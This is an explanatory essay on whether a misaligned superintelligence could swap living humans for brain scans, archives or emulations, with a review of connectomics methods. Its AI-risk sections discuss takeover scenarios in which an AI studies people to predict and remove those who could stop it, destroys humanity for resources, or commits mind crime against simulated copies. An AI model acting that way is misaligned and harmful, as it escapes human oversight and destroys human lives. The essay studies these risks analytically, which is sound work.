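# Brain scanning, recordings and simulation as substitutes for living human subjects

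## What does it mean to replace living people with recordings?

Much of the literature on advanced AI deals with a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly every cognitive task, whose goals give no weight to human welfare. Such a system might still find it useful to know how people reason, how their societies hold together, and what sort of mind evolution produced on Earth. Humans would then have informational value for it, meaning that what it learned from them could further its own goals. This seems to be a reason to keep people alive, but its strength depends on whether living people are the only source of the knowledge. If the superintelligence could make a good enough record of humanity, it might keep the record and repurpose the land, energy and matter that people use.

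Three things could stand in for a living subject, a biological human whom someone can observe, question or experiment on.

The first is a destructive scan, which records a brain's fine structure but destroys the brain. A machine fixes a dead woman's brain with chemicals, cuts it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and images each slice with an electron microscope, producing a very large file of images. Neuroscientists already do this on a small scale. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show its synapses is about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, or 0.00007% of the whole brain, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

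A behavioural archive is a stored record of what people said, wrote and did, without any recording of their brains. One example would be thirty years of a man's e-mails, purchases and phone locations. These archives can be made without a laboratory, and many already exist.

A running emulation is a software model of a brain that takes inputs and produces responses. Suppose an operator plays a recording of a trial to an emulated juror and notes the verdict. The operator then resets the juror to its starting state and plays the trial again with one witness left out. No one could run that experiment on a living juror, who would remember the first trial, so in some respects an emulation would be a better research subject than the person it replaced.

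A scan or an archive can't answer a new question by itself. An emulation built from the scan, or a statistical model built from the archive, would have to compute the answer. A destructive scan can never be updated because the brain no longer exists, whereas an archive can grow for as long as the people in it are alive. A running emulation changes in response to whatever its operator feeds it, so its history soon differs from the one the original person would have had.

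### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and, when they excite it enough, sends out a brief electrical pulse called a spike. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes its signal to the next, usually by releasing a chemical. Synapses differ in strength, and experience changes them, so neuroscientists look to them for much of the physical basis of memory. The usual estimates for an adult human are about 86 billion neurons and more than 100 trillion synapses.

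A connectome is a map of a brain's neurons and the synapses that join them. Complete connectomes exist for the roundworm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly. In the cubic millimetre of human cortex, researchers had fully checked the traced shapes of only 104 neurons, out of roughly 16,000 identified cells, when Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed the field in September 2025. A connectome also describes only structure. How each cell responds to a signal depends partly on chemistry that electron microscopes barely register, so anyone building a working model of a brain from its connectome still has to supply the behaviour of the parts.

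### Simulation and emulation

In everyday use, "simulation" and "emulation" mean nearly the same thing. Brain researchers take their distinction between the two from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation reproduces the internal causes of those results, at some suitable level of description.

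They also give a stricter version in symbols. A system has a state *x*(*t*) at time *t*. Given inputs *I*, the state changes by a rule *f*, so that *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)), and the system produces outputs *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)). A second system has its own state *X*, rule *F* and output function *G*. It simulates the first if, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs, its outputs match to within some tolerance. It emulates the first if, in addition, *F* is the same rule as *f*, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Emulation is therefore a more demanding kind of simulation. A look-up table that listed all the right outputs would simulate the first system without emulating it.

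Elsewhere in the same report, Sandberg and Bostrom also define an emulation as having all the relevant properties of the original, and a simulation as having only some. They acknowledge that this distinction depends on which properties count as relevant. Software that emulates an old computer copies the contents of its memory and the operations of its processor, but leaves out the currents in the transistors because nothing a user cares about depends on them. Nobody yet knows which features of a brain an emulation could leave out.

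Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the 2008 distinction and add that the modeller must choose a level of biophysical detail at which the causes have to match. They give the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. It can learn the diarist's style and opinions and do well on subjects the diary covers. If asked about a childhood event the diarist never wrote down, it will most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The problem lies more in the diary than in the language model, because a diary records far too little to determine the state of the writer's brain.

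The choice between simulation and emulation determines which questions an agent can ask about people. A simulation may be adequate for questions that resemble those already answered in the record. An emulation should also handle unfamiliar ones, and it allows experiments that a model built from a diary can't, because it has parts that correspond to neurons. The operator can silence a group of them and watch what happens to the person's speech or patience.

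An agent might be able to emulate a brain without understanding brains very well. Sandberg and Bostrom suppose that emulation requires only a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes state, not a theory of why the whole is organised as it is. The agent could gain that understanding later by studying the emulation. They also distinguish a mind emulation, which is detailed enough to produce the effects of having a mind, from a person emulation, which reproduces one particular mind. A mind emulation might be enough for an agent curious about human psychology in general, but to find out what a particular head of state would have done in a given crisis, the agent would need an emulation of that person.

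Zanichelli and colleagues treat a model's faithfulness as a separate, measurable matter, so a model could be built in the right way to count as an emulation and still predict its original badly. Finding out requires validation, which means comparing the model with observations of the original that were not used to build it. Somebody has to make those observations while the original is alive.

### Where the idea comes from

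In the chapter "Is the Default Outcome Doom?" of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher and co-author of the 2008 report, imagines a superintelligence that creates trillions of conscious simulated humans to improve its understanding of psychology and sociology. It places them in artificial environments, exposes them to various stimuli and studies their reactions. Once it has nothing more to learn from them, it may destroy them, much as laboratories kill rats at the end of an experiment. Bostrom calls this "mind crime" and thinks it could amount to genocide, with more victims than any in history. He uses the word "simulation" more broadly here than he and Sandberg did in 2008, and has in mind models detailed enough to be comparable to emulations.

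The victims of mind crime are the copies. The philosopher John Danaher, in a summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, ranked it below the other catastrophic failures in Bostrom's chapter because the harm falls on virtual beings inside the machine. A comment under *Superintelligence 12*, Katja Grace's reading-group notes on the chapter, raised a similar doubt, observing that mind crime does not stop actual humans from going about their business. That is true of mind crime itself, but the danger to living people in Bostrom's book comes from another argument, which Danaher also summarizes. Almost any goal gives a superintelligence a motive to acquire resources, and humans either consist of resources or depend on them. The usefulness of living humans as objects of study might have restrained that motive, but it would no longer do so if copies were just as useful.

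A more recent version is in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. On a page titled *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* they consider an AI that cares about preserving its own history. They suggest it might keep human brains "in amber", or store the former arrangement of people's atoms in a digital file. It might occasionally run emulations of humans in a controlled setting. They also imagine its probes meeting a distant civilisation that wants to buy a copy of the record of Earth and runs the people in it for its own purposes. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as exotic exceptions, since they mostly expect a superintelligence to kill people and keep nothing. But in each case the AI needs only the record and doesn't have to keep anyone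 alive.

Tom Dekan argues the opposite in his essay *AI Needs Us?* He assumes a superintelligence that wants to know as much as possible, and holds that it would have to preserve humanity because any model of human beings leaves something out and people are too complex to compress into one. A reader's reply under the essay comes close to making the case for replacement. The reader wrote that the AI would need some real humans to calibrate its simulations, but would no longer need humans after that. Dekan doubted that it could ever complete the calibration.

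### The substitution argument

Spelled out, the reasoning in that reply has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The superintelligence values humans only for the information it can get from them.
2. A record can hold the information it wants.
3. The record costs less than keeping people.
4. What living people would add later is not worth the cost of keeping them.
5. So the superintelligence has no informational reason to keep them alive.

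Premise 1 is an assumption about what the AI wants. An AI that cared about people for their own sake, or needed them as workers or trading partners, would have reasons to keep them alive that the argument does not address. One could also doubt that the AI would want information about people. Yudkowsky and Soares think it unlikely that a superintelligence would find humans especially interesting, since for almost any set of interests it could build other minds that were more rewarding to study. If they are right, it hardly matters whether recordings could replace living people, because the AI would have little use for the information in any form.

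Premise 2 can mean two different things. On the demanding reading, the record must be able to settle any question that observing or testing the living person could settle. On the modest reading, it must contain enough for the superintelligence's purposes. A coarse statistical model might be enough to forecast how a population will respond to a rise in food prices, but it would be of little help in finding out how one particular woman would respond to a drug that no one has ever taken. Dekan's case rests mainly on the demanding reading, since it starts from the observation that no map is identical to its territory. He accepts that a rough model would do for routine purposes but replies that it would still miss rare events and unexpected innovations. That may be so, but it damages the argument only if the AI's purposes depend on such events. One cannot judge whether a record is good enough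 without knowing what the superintelligence wants to learn, and an AI that expects its questions to change will need a more complete record than one with a fixed list.

The modest standard may be lower for a superintelligence than for human scientists. Bostrom suggests, in a passage about keeping dangerous information away from an AI, that a superintelligence might infer a great deal from evidence that looks meagre to us. It might therefore learn much from an archive that a historian would find too thin to use. This is speculation about an agent that does not exist. If two different brains would have left exactly the same traces, even a superintelligence could not tell from the traces which brain had left them.

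Premise 3 compares two ways of getting the same information. If leaving a few thousand people alone and questioning them when needed took fewer resources than scanning and emulating them, the superintelligence would have no motive to replace them. The comparison must also count the other uses of the resources that living people need. Another reader raised this point against Dekan, arguing that an AI devoted to learning could learn more digits of pi by building more computers, and could build them from the atoms in human bodies. Dekan answered that a superintelligence would prefer complex subjects to simple ones, but this assumption about its values would need a separate defense.

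Premise 4 is necessary because even a perfect record of humanity today would not include the ideas people go on to have, the institutions they form or the children they raise. Observing these would probably always have some value. Bostrom argues that an AI with the goal of making a million paperclips would go on counting them indefinitely, since it could never be entirely certain that it had reached the number. Similarly, a superintelligence could never be entirely certain that its record of humanity was complete, and living people would always offer some chance of catching an error. The premise therefore has to be that what living people add is worth less than the resources they use, not that they add nothing. The conclusion in line 5 is safest when read the same way, as the claim that the AI has no informational reason strong enough to justify the resources needed to keep anyone alive.

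The argument also depends on timing. Before a validated record exists, the same four premises give a superintelligence some reason to protect the people it would record, because it could not undo a destructive scan that turned out to be faulty.

Even if one of the premises fails, it follows only that the superintelligence has some reason to keep some people. A need for fresh observations might justify keeping a hundred subjects for a decade and no more. A superintelligence that finds people worth observing also won't necessarily treat them well. If it wanted to know how people respond to hunger or isolation, it would have a reason to impose both. One of the replies to Dekan pictured thousands of planets populated by real human beings under artificial skies, all of them experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that the outcome would be horrible if an AI did find something like humans to be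 the most fascinating thing possible. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue more generally that a civilisation, like a person, can meet a fate worse than death, such as survival in conditions where most people suffer enormously for most of their lives.

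## What could a superintelligence want to learn from humans?

Whether a record could replace living people depends on what the superintelligence wants to learn. Writers on AI risk have suggested several uses for knowledge about humans, mostly in passing while arguing over whether an AI would leave anyone alive. Some uses require statistics on a population, and others require knowledge of particular individuals. A few questions, such as how a language changes over a century, are about a functioning society, and examining people one at a time could not answer them.

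### Predicting people who can still interfere

An AI that has not yet secured its position has a practical reason to understand people, because they might stop it. In *But why would the AI kill us*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Nate Soares writes that humans who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might seriously rival the first. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, names missile launches and sabotage as other dangers to the AI.

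For most of this, the AI would need population statistics, such as how quickly the public would notice a threat or how many engineers would refuse an order. It would also need good models of a few individuals, including heads of state and the people who can cut the power to a data centre. The data would become outdated quickly, since people change their plans when they learn what they are facing.

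An AI that studies people because they are a threat would need to do so only while they remain one. Soares thinks an AI would probably find it easier to take humanity apart than to secure all its own infrastructure against whatever people built next. An AI that agreed with him would study people closely until it could safely get rid of them, and better forecasts of their behavior would let it do so sooner. Greenblatt mentions that sparing people might help the AI keep human allies during a transitional period, but this has little to do with what the AI could learn from them.

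### Biology and the genome

*Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter to a future AI, argues for preserving humanity on the basis of option value, the value of keeping a choice open when one expects to know more later. An AI that plans to turn planet-sized masses into computers should expect to learn far more than it knows now. It might discover a reason to want advanced biological life after destroying it. The AI could perhaps resurrect the human ecosystem, but the letter warns that this might take more resources than preserving it.

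The difficulty of recreating humans for study would depend on what the AI had stored. A human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, each one of four, so it fits into roughly 775 megabytes at two bits a letter, and any two people's genomes are more than 99% identical. Sequencing everyone alive would take far less work than scanning their brains. But a genome is of limited use without a cell to read it, and a human embryo needs a womb or a substitute for one. The AI would therefore want living or frozen cells, tissue from every organ, and measurements of how bodies grow, age and fall ill.

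All of this requires a varied sample of the population, but rarely a particular person. Frozen cells can outlast their donors. A forty-year experiment on a whole body would still require a body, but an AI with good enough biotechnology could grow one when needed.

### History and culture

Yudkowsky and Soares think it very unlikely that an AI would both care specifically about its own history and want living humans for that purpose. An AI that did not treasure its history might still study it to learn why its goals had turned out as they did. It could examine the company that trained it, the text it learned from and the culture that produced both.

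Much of that evidence is already in behavioural archives, but they lack what nobody wrote down. A retired engineer may be the only person who remembers why her team abandoned one training method for another, and the last speaker of an undocumented language is the only good source on its grammar. The AI would have to question such people, or find some way to read their memories, before they died. Once it had done so, living people could tell it little more about the past. They would go on making new history only if they still lived as a functioning society.

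### Values and how people reflect on them

An AI could want to know what humans value without sharing those values. The most direct use for this knowledge is in proposals to make AI good. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines telling an AI to be moral according to a blend of thinkers such as Dostoevsky, Martin Luther King and Peter Singer, if they knew all true facts and had no biases. To follow that instruction, the AI would have to work out how people's views change when they learn more and think longer.

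An AI like that would care about more than information, so the substitution argument doesn't apply to it. An indifferent AI might need the same knowledge if it had to satisfy somebody who did care. Greenblatt, for example, counts scanning a person's brain and running the result as death unless the person would accept it on reflection. An AI that had promised someone else that it would keep humans alive on those terms would have to predict whether each person would accept the procedure on reflection.

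Surveys, diaries and court judgments show what people have concluded, but they are weaker evidence of how someone would reason about a choice that no one has yet faced. People also change one another's minds. Slavery came to seem intolerable partly because of campaigns, revolts and public arguments, and a model of individual consciences, however detailed, would miss their influence. Studying moral reasoning therefore calls for studying particular individuals in depth, within a society where they can argue, although a society of emulations might be enough.

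### Humans as a sample of evolved intelligence

Humans are the only technological species that an AI built on Earth could study directly. If the AI spreads into space, it may meet other species, or AIs that other species built, and some of them may be dangerous. So even an AI that wanted only paperclips would have reason to learn what evolution tends to produce, such as whether intelligent species usually form states, whether they keep agreements with strangers, and what goals they accidentally give their machines. Alexander predicts that a curious superintelligence would run simulations from brain scans to learn the general principles of intelligent life, and would then simulate a trillion entities of roughly that kind.

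One species is a small sample. Suppose the AI wants to estimate what share of intelligent species keep agreements with strangers, and starts by treating every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Its expected share is then 1/2. If it examines *n* species independently and *s* of them have the trait, Laplace's rule of succession gives a new expected share of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Finding the trait in humans raises the expected share from 1/2 to 2/3. Examining another billion humans leaves it at 2/3, because all humans share one evolutionary history and *n* is still 1.

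Studying humans further could explain why the trait evolved, and the explanation might apply to other species that faced similar pressures. But that work would probably bring diminishing returns, and the AI could instead study apes, crows and octopuses, or breed artificial organisms to test a hypothesis that human history can only illustrate. It would want good records of human biology, psychology and institutions, but it is hard to see why it would need any particular person.

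### Records as goods for trade

An AI might keep a record that doesn't interest it if someone else would pay for it. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story in which probes sell a copy of the record of Earth to a distant civilisation, though they consider this a remote possibility.

Greenblatt takes trade more seriously. He guesses that if misaligned AIs, meaning AIs that act flagrantly against their developers' intentions, seized power, about half of the people then alive would die and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. His estimates aren't higher partly because another party might compensate the AIs for sparing people. That party might be an alien civilisation they later meet, or one they never meet but deal with through acausal trade, in which agents that cannot communicate predict one another's choices and each does what the other wants because it expects the same in return.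 Greenblatt thinks that powerful beings who care whether humans survive probably exist somewhere, and that a few of them could offer enough compensation.

In a later comment, he estimated a probability of about 75% that trade would make it worthwhile for the AIs to use more than a ten-billionth of their resources to keep humans alive. He was assuming that the AIs care about acausal trade and that nobody offers more for a different outcome.

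Another commenter doubted that most alien buyers would insist on humans being kept alive. Some might prefer a pristine copy in storage to a population that had spent millions of years in poor conditions. Others might want humans as curiosities. An AI that stored people digitally could rebuild the solar system later for a customer who wanted one, so it would lose only the few buyers who insisted on an uninterrupted original. It might also get a better price by letting altruists bid against what the commenter called "Weird Curious Zookeepers". Greenblatt replied that he would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something that humans consider nearly as bad as death. He expects much of the motive for keeping humans alive to come from a wish to respect their preferences, and many people would prefer not to have their brains scanned.

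In a reply to Greenblatt on Twitter, Soares (So8res) called the sale of human backups a rather specific and narrow outcome and doubted that it deserved a high probability. He also expected most versions of it to involve a step that most people would call death. A buyer might purchase several copies of the same person, wait billions of years before running them, or distort their minds before restoring them. Soares therefore does not think every explanation of the basic danger of AI needs a caveat about this possibility, though he is happy to acknowledge it when asked and accepts that some people think it likely.

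Part of this dispute is about what counts as "death". Another commenter pointed out that an AI might leave its scans paused until a suitable customer appeared, which would amount to death if none ever did. Greenblatt agreed that never being run would amount to death, but thought that running some scans would take so few resources that almost any motive would be enough.

The rest of the dispute depends on what the buyers want. A buyer who wants information about humans can take a copy, and may prefer one, but a buyer who insists that the original people go on living cares about the people themselves, and that buyer's money gives the AI a reason to protect them that is separate from their informational value. Buyers who want information would also need some assurance that the minds they receive are those of real people. An AI able to run human minds could presumably invent billions that never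 existed, and it could have manufactured living humans too, so delivering living humans would not prove that they were the originals.

### What each use requires

| Use | What the AI would need | Does the use end once people are gone? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting people who can interfere | Population statistics, with models of a few powerful individuals, both kept current | Yes |
| Biology and the genome | A varied population sample of genomes, cells, tissue and medical data | No |
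| History and culture | Archives of working societies and the memories of particular individuals | No for the past, but no new history follows |
| Values and reflection | Particular individuals in depth, and a working society in which they argue | Only if no goal or bargain still depends on what people would have wanted |
| A sample of evolved intelligence | Population statistics and the history of a working society | No, though other species could make it less important |
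| Sale to aliens | Particular individuals, and for some buyers a whole society | No, a sale could come billions of years later |

All of these uses except predicting opponents could continue after humans are gone. That gives an AI a motive to make good records of humans while it can, and a weaker motive to keep humans alive.

### Would a curious AI keep people because they are interesting?

Elon Musk has based a plan for AI safety on the idea that humans are worth watching. Introducing his company xAI in an online talk in July 2023, he said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". As Rachel Shin reported in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.* (2023), he reasoned that a superintelligence would find humanity much more interesting than its absence. He thought that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system were probably less interesting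 than people.

Musk gave a fuller version of the argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. He argued that an AI that wants to understand the universe would want to know where humanity is going, and would therefore want humanity to continue. Patel objected that people may be more interesting than rocks but less interesting than what an AI could turn them into. Musk replied that eliminating humanity would yield only a minuscule increase in the number of robots, all alike, while the AI would "lose the information associated with humanity" and never see how people might have developed. Patel pointed out that the AI could build a million different varieties of robot, though he allowed that it might keep humans as well. Musk presented his argument in terms of probabilities and did not claim that an AI would necessarily keep to its mission.

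Musk returned to the subject in an October 2026 interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson. *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a summary on the Chinese site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), reports his view that curiosity would lead an AI to regard human civilisation as a high-value evolutionary sample. The summary also says a superintelligence would treat humans much as humans treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, observing them from a distance without trying to rule them.

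Musk's point about the robots is better than his comparison with rocks, because in it he compares what humans add with what the AI could gain from the same resources. In effect, he rejects premise 4 of the substitution argument, which is that living people would not add enough to justify the resources needed to keep them. But he doesn't separate the loss of information about humanity as it is now from the loss of information about its future. A good record made in advance would prevent only the first loss.

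Alexander answered the 2023 version within days. He observed that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but this seldom benefits the flies. A curious AI, he argued, might make half of humanity flourish and the other half suffer as a control group. It might also lose interest in flourishing humans, just as scientists raised colonies of contented rats, learned what happened and went back to crueller experiments. Or it might find it inefficient to study an intact society. It could dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles, then run simulations, some with people as crudely modelled as the citizens of the computer game SimCity, who have little more than traffic preferences. Alexander predicted that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporise the originals as unnecessary and inconvenient, and eventually use the Earth's atoms for a giant particle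 accelerator. The accelerator is partly a joke, but the rest illustrates the substitution argument. It assumes that scans and simulations would be good enough to replace living people, which Alexander does not try to establish.

Yudkowsky and Soares focus on the alternatives to humans in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, a page of their book's online supplement. They imagine an AI that loves symmetry. Humans are symmetrical, but the AI could rearrange their atoms into something more symmetrical. Even if it preferred human bodies, it could clone the most symmetrical person alive and store the clones using few resources, much as farmers bred hens to lay faster and then caged them. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to an AI that values truth. They argue that for any concrete measure of truth-seeking, humans living freely will be far from the best way to score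 well. Valuing variety wouldn't favor humans either, they argue, since a superintelligence could design minds that are far more diverse and take fewer resources to run.

Much depends on what "curious" would mean in an actual AI. Alexander describes an AI that wants complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system. It could get that knowledge by emptying the solar system, since there would then be nothing left to know. An AI that valued the act of finding things out would have no such motive, yet the two might behave identically in training. An AI that measured interest by information-theoretic complexity would find random noise much more interesting than people, because random strings are the hardest to compress. *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful*, another critique of the xAI plan, concludes that instilling the right sort of curiosity would be about as hard as instilling good values.

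These replies work well if the AI's interest is general. If it wants complex minds, surprises or true statements, it can probably build better sources of them than humans. The replies are weaker if it wants to know what actually happened on Earth. An invented civilisation might have a richer history than ours, but studying it would not explain why the Bronze Age palaces of Greece fell around 1200 BC. The replies are also weaker if the AI wants to know what evolution produces. Minds it designed would mostly reflect its own assumptions, so it would need to check them against a case it did not design, just as astronomers who simulate galaxies still need to observe real ones.

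An AI could therefore be interested in real events even if other minds are more fascinating, and it might have practical reasons for that interest without being curious by nature. But it would mostly be interested in evidence about the past, which a careful AI could collect and keep. Musk needs the AI to want to watch what real people do next, and for longer than Alexander's scientists wanted to watch their rats. The AI would also have to leave people a good deal of freedom, because a population in a reserve, with a superintelligence controlling its surroundings, would mainly show how humans behave in a reserve.

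## What does a destructive brain scan capture, and what does it miss?

A superintelligence that wanted to record particular people in depth would probably try to scan their brains, because behavioural archives leave out most of what people remember and think. Destructive scans show the shapes and connections of neurons in great detail, but only some of the brain's chemistry and none of its activity.

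### How a brain becomes a wiring diagram

The first step is fixation, in which a technician pumps a preservative through an animal's blood vessels. This kills the animal and locks the proteins in its brain in place before they decay. The technician then removes the brain and stains it with a heavy metal such as osmium, which makes the cell membranes stand out under an electron microscope. The microscope images the brain slice by slice. Software aligns the images into a three-dimensional stack and traces each neuron from one image to the next. Finally, people proofread the result, rejoining neurons that the software split and separating neurons that it merged.

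Proofreading takes so much work because small error rates add up over long distances. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that one millimetre of axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output, crosses 50,000 images when imaged every 20 nanometres. If the software has a one-in-50,000 chance of losing the axon at each step, the chance that it follows the whole millimetre correctly is (1 − 1/50,000)^50,000, or about 37%. Many axons in a human brain are several centimetres long, and at that error rate the software would almost never trace one from end to end.

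Lost or damaged sections make the problem worse. *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* (Park, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent scan of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain in which missing sections forced the researchers to reconstruct parts of the volume separately. In the largest part, proofreading about 1,500 cells took more than a million corrections, or roughly 700 per cell.

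Reconstructing neurons from brain scans is getting faster. In the fruit fly, an early effort to reconstruct 120 neurons took an average of 11.2 hours of labour per neuron, and by 2021 better software had cut proofreading to 19 minutes. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, PATHFINDER, a newer tool from Google Research, can proofread automatically with very high accuracy.

### Electron microscopy and expansion microscopy

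An electron microscope resolves details a few nanometres across, fine enough to follow the thinnest axons and see individual synapses. Depth resolution is coarser and depends on how the tissue is sliced or milled. A diamond knife usually cuts sections 25 to 100 nanometres thick, while a beam of ions can mill away 5 to 20 nanometres at a time.

The images mostly show where the metal stain collected, so they reveal little about molecules. They do not directly show which chemical a neuron releases at its synapses, which receptors on the next neuron detect it, or which ion channels control how readily a cell fires. Researchers can sometimes infer these from shape, because synapses that excite the next neuron look different from those that inhibit it. Electron microscopy also tends to miss gap junctions, where two cells connect electrically.

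A light microscope can find particular molecules, because a researcher can attach a fluorescent dye to an antibody that binds to one protein. But it blurs together objects less than about 200 to 300 nanometres apart, which is far too coarse for tracing densely packed neurons. Expansion microscopy avoids this limit by enlarging the tissue. The researcher forms a gel throughout the tissue, anchors the proteins to it, loosens the bonds that hold the tissue together and adds water. The gel swells and carries the proteins apart while roughly preserving their arrangement.

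One version is LICONN (light-microscopy-based connectomics), which Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues tested on mouse brain tissue in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (2025). They expanded the tissue twice, to about 16 times its original length in each direction. Their microscope could resolve about 280 nanometres across the image and 730 in depth, which corresponds to roughly 20 and 50 nanometres in the original tissue. The expansion also multiplied the volume to be imaged nearly 4,000 times, but a standard microscope still imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in six and a half hours.

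Tavakoli and colleagues tested whether the images were good enough by using mice in which some neurons made a fluorescent protein that revealed their true paths. Two people who could not see the fluorescent signal traced 37 stretches of axon, 0.88 millimetres in all, and took one wrong path. On dendrites, the branches that receive most of a neuron's input, they correctly identified 259 of 289 spines, the small protrusions where most excitatory synapses form.

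Tavakoli and colleagues also used molecular labels in the same samples to locate proteins on the sending and receiving sides of synapses, a calcium channel, a receptor for the neurotransmitter glutamate, and connexin-43, which forms gap junctions between support cells called astrocytes. The labels let them distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses directly. But LICONN detects only a small selection of a neuron's proteins. Researchers have to choose each label in advance and can image only a few colours at once, and the expansion damages some of the sites where antibodies bind.

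Park and colleagues use labels for a different purpose, to help software trace neurons. Their method, PRISM, comes from E11 Bio (2025), a nonprofit research organisation, and is described in a preprint that has not yet passed peer review. They injected a mouse's hippocampus with viruses carrying genes for 18 marker proteins. Each infected neuron made a random subset of these proteins, which acted as a barcode. The researchers then expanded the tissue fivefold and stained it repeatedly to read all 18 markers and five synaptic proteins. With the barcodes, the software could trace neurons about eight times as far before making an error as it could with a single colour, and could reconnect fibres across gaps of up to hundreds of micrometres.

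Eighteen markers allow 2^18 − 1, or 262,143, different barcodes. If neurons in a human brain used them equally often, about 330,000 neurons would share each one. Giving every neuron its own barcode would take at least 37 markers, and because each cell receives its code at random, it would take many more to make duplicates rare. Duplicates matter less when the neurons are far apart, since the software also uses shape and position. Delivery may be a harder problem, because the viruses have to reach every neuron and the proteins have to spread along its whole length. The neurons also have to make the proteins themselves, so a superintelligence would have to start treating people while they were alive and could not add these barcodes to brains it had already chemically fixed.

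| | Electron microscopy | LICONN | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion of the tissue | None | About 16 times | 5 times |
| Detail in the original tissue | A few nanometres across; sections usually 5 to 100 nm thick | About 20 nm across and 50 nm in depth | Image elements of 35 × 35 × 80 nm |
| Molecules it reads | Very few, mostly inferred from shape | Chosen proteins, a few at a time | 18 barcode proteins and 5 synaptic proteins |
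| Example of what researchers have imaged | About 1 mm³ of human cortex | About 0.001 mm³ of mouse cortex | About 0.01 mm³ of mouse hippocampus |

### What scientists have scanned so far

In 1979, Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, advised neuroscientists not to ask for the impossible, such as the exact wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue and the way all its neurons were firing (Princeton University, 2025).

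In 1986, John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues published the first complete wiring diagram of any animal's nervous system. They traced the 300 or so neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* by hand, combining images of several worms. About ten complete worm maps now exist, covering both sexes and five stages of development. Scientists have also mapped the adult female fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Januszewski and Jain announced in *A connectomics milestone* (September 2026) that a complete map of the male fly's brain and central nervous system had been published, and called it the largest brain map to date. Several teams have imaged whole brains of larval zebrafish, but they were still proofreading the results when Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025.

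The best-studied piece of mammalian brain is about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. Researchers at Baylor College of Medicine recorded almost 76,000 of its neurons while the living mouse watched two hours of video, according to Scientific American's *Biggest Brain Map Ever Shows Mouse Neurons in Stunning Detail*. Researchers at the Allen Institute then cut the tissue into more than 25,000 slices, as Lab Manager reported, and a Princeton team used machine learning to reconstruct the cells. The reconstruction contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The New York Times (2025) put the dataset at 1.6 petabytes, or 1.6 million gigabytes. The experiment came close to what Crick had called impossible, although more than a third of the neurons in the volume were not recorded. It covered about 0.2% of the mouse's brain, and current projects aim for ten times as much.

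The human sample came from an operation for epilepsy, in which a surgeon had to remove a little healthy tissue to reach a lesion. Researchers cut the fragment into 5,019 sections, each 30 nanometres thick, and spent a year imaging them (Popular Science, *See the most detailed map of human brain matter ever created*). Stacked, the sections are only 0.15 millimetres thick, with a total volume of about a cubic millimetre. Encoding the sample took 1.4 petabytes (Marini, 2024, *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds*).

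Zanichelli and colleagues write that this fragment is 0.00007% of a human brain. That is about right, since one cubic millimetre out of about 1.2 million is roughly 0.00008%. A table in the same report gives 0.000001%, which is about 80 times too small.

Researchers can image larger volumes if they accept less detail. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* describes how Wang and colleagues expanded a mouse's olfactory bulb twofold in each dimension, from about 32 to 259 cubic millimetres, and then imaged it in ten days. They could reconstruct axons, but the images were too coarse for some dendrites and synapses.

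No human brain scan yet comes close to recording a person. Many of the axons in a cubic millimetre of cortex come from neurons outside it, so a map of that fragment cannot show which neurons they belong to, let alone what the person remembered.

### What a fixed brain does not show

Some information disappears when the preservative enters the brain. Neurons stop firing, and the differences in electrical charge and chemical concentration that drive their signals fade. Whatever the person was thinking at that moment is probably lost. *Structural brain preservation* suggests that short-term memory depends on unstable states of brain cells that current methods are unlikely to preserve. Tavakoli and colleagues note that the preservative also distorts the gaps between cells, although they could still tell neighboring neurons apart in their images.

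Long-term memory seems to be more durable. Surgeons sometimes cool patients so deeply that electrical activity in their brains stops, and the patients later recover with their memories and personalities largely intact. Avalanche victims have survived something similar. This is good evidence that long-term memories are not stored in ongoing electrical activity. But these patients' cells stay alive and keep all their molecules, whereas a scanner would have to find and read whichever molecules matter.

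Other information, notably synaptic strength, can remain in the fixed tissue without appearing in the images. A map can show that one neuron forms five synapses on another, but how much a signal from the first changes the second depends partly on receptor types and other proteins. Labeling a receptor shows where it is, but not necessarily how strongly it responded when the person was alive.

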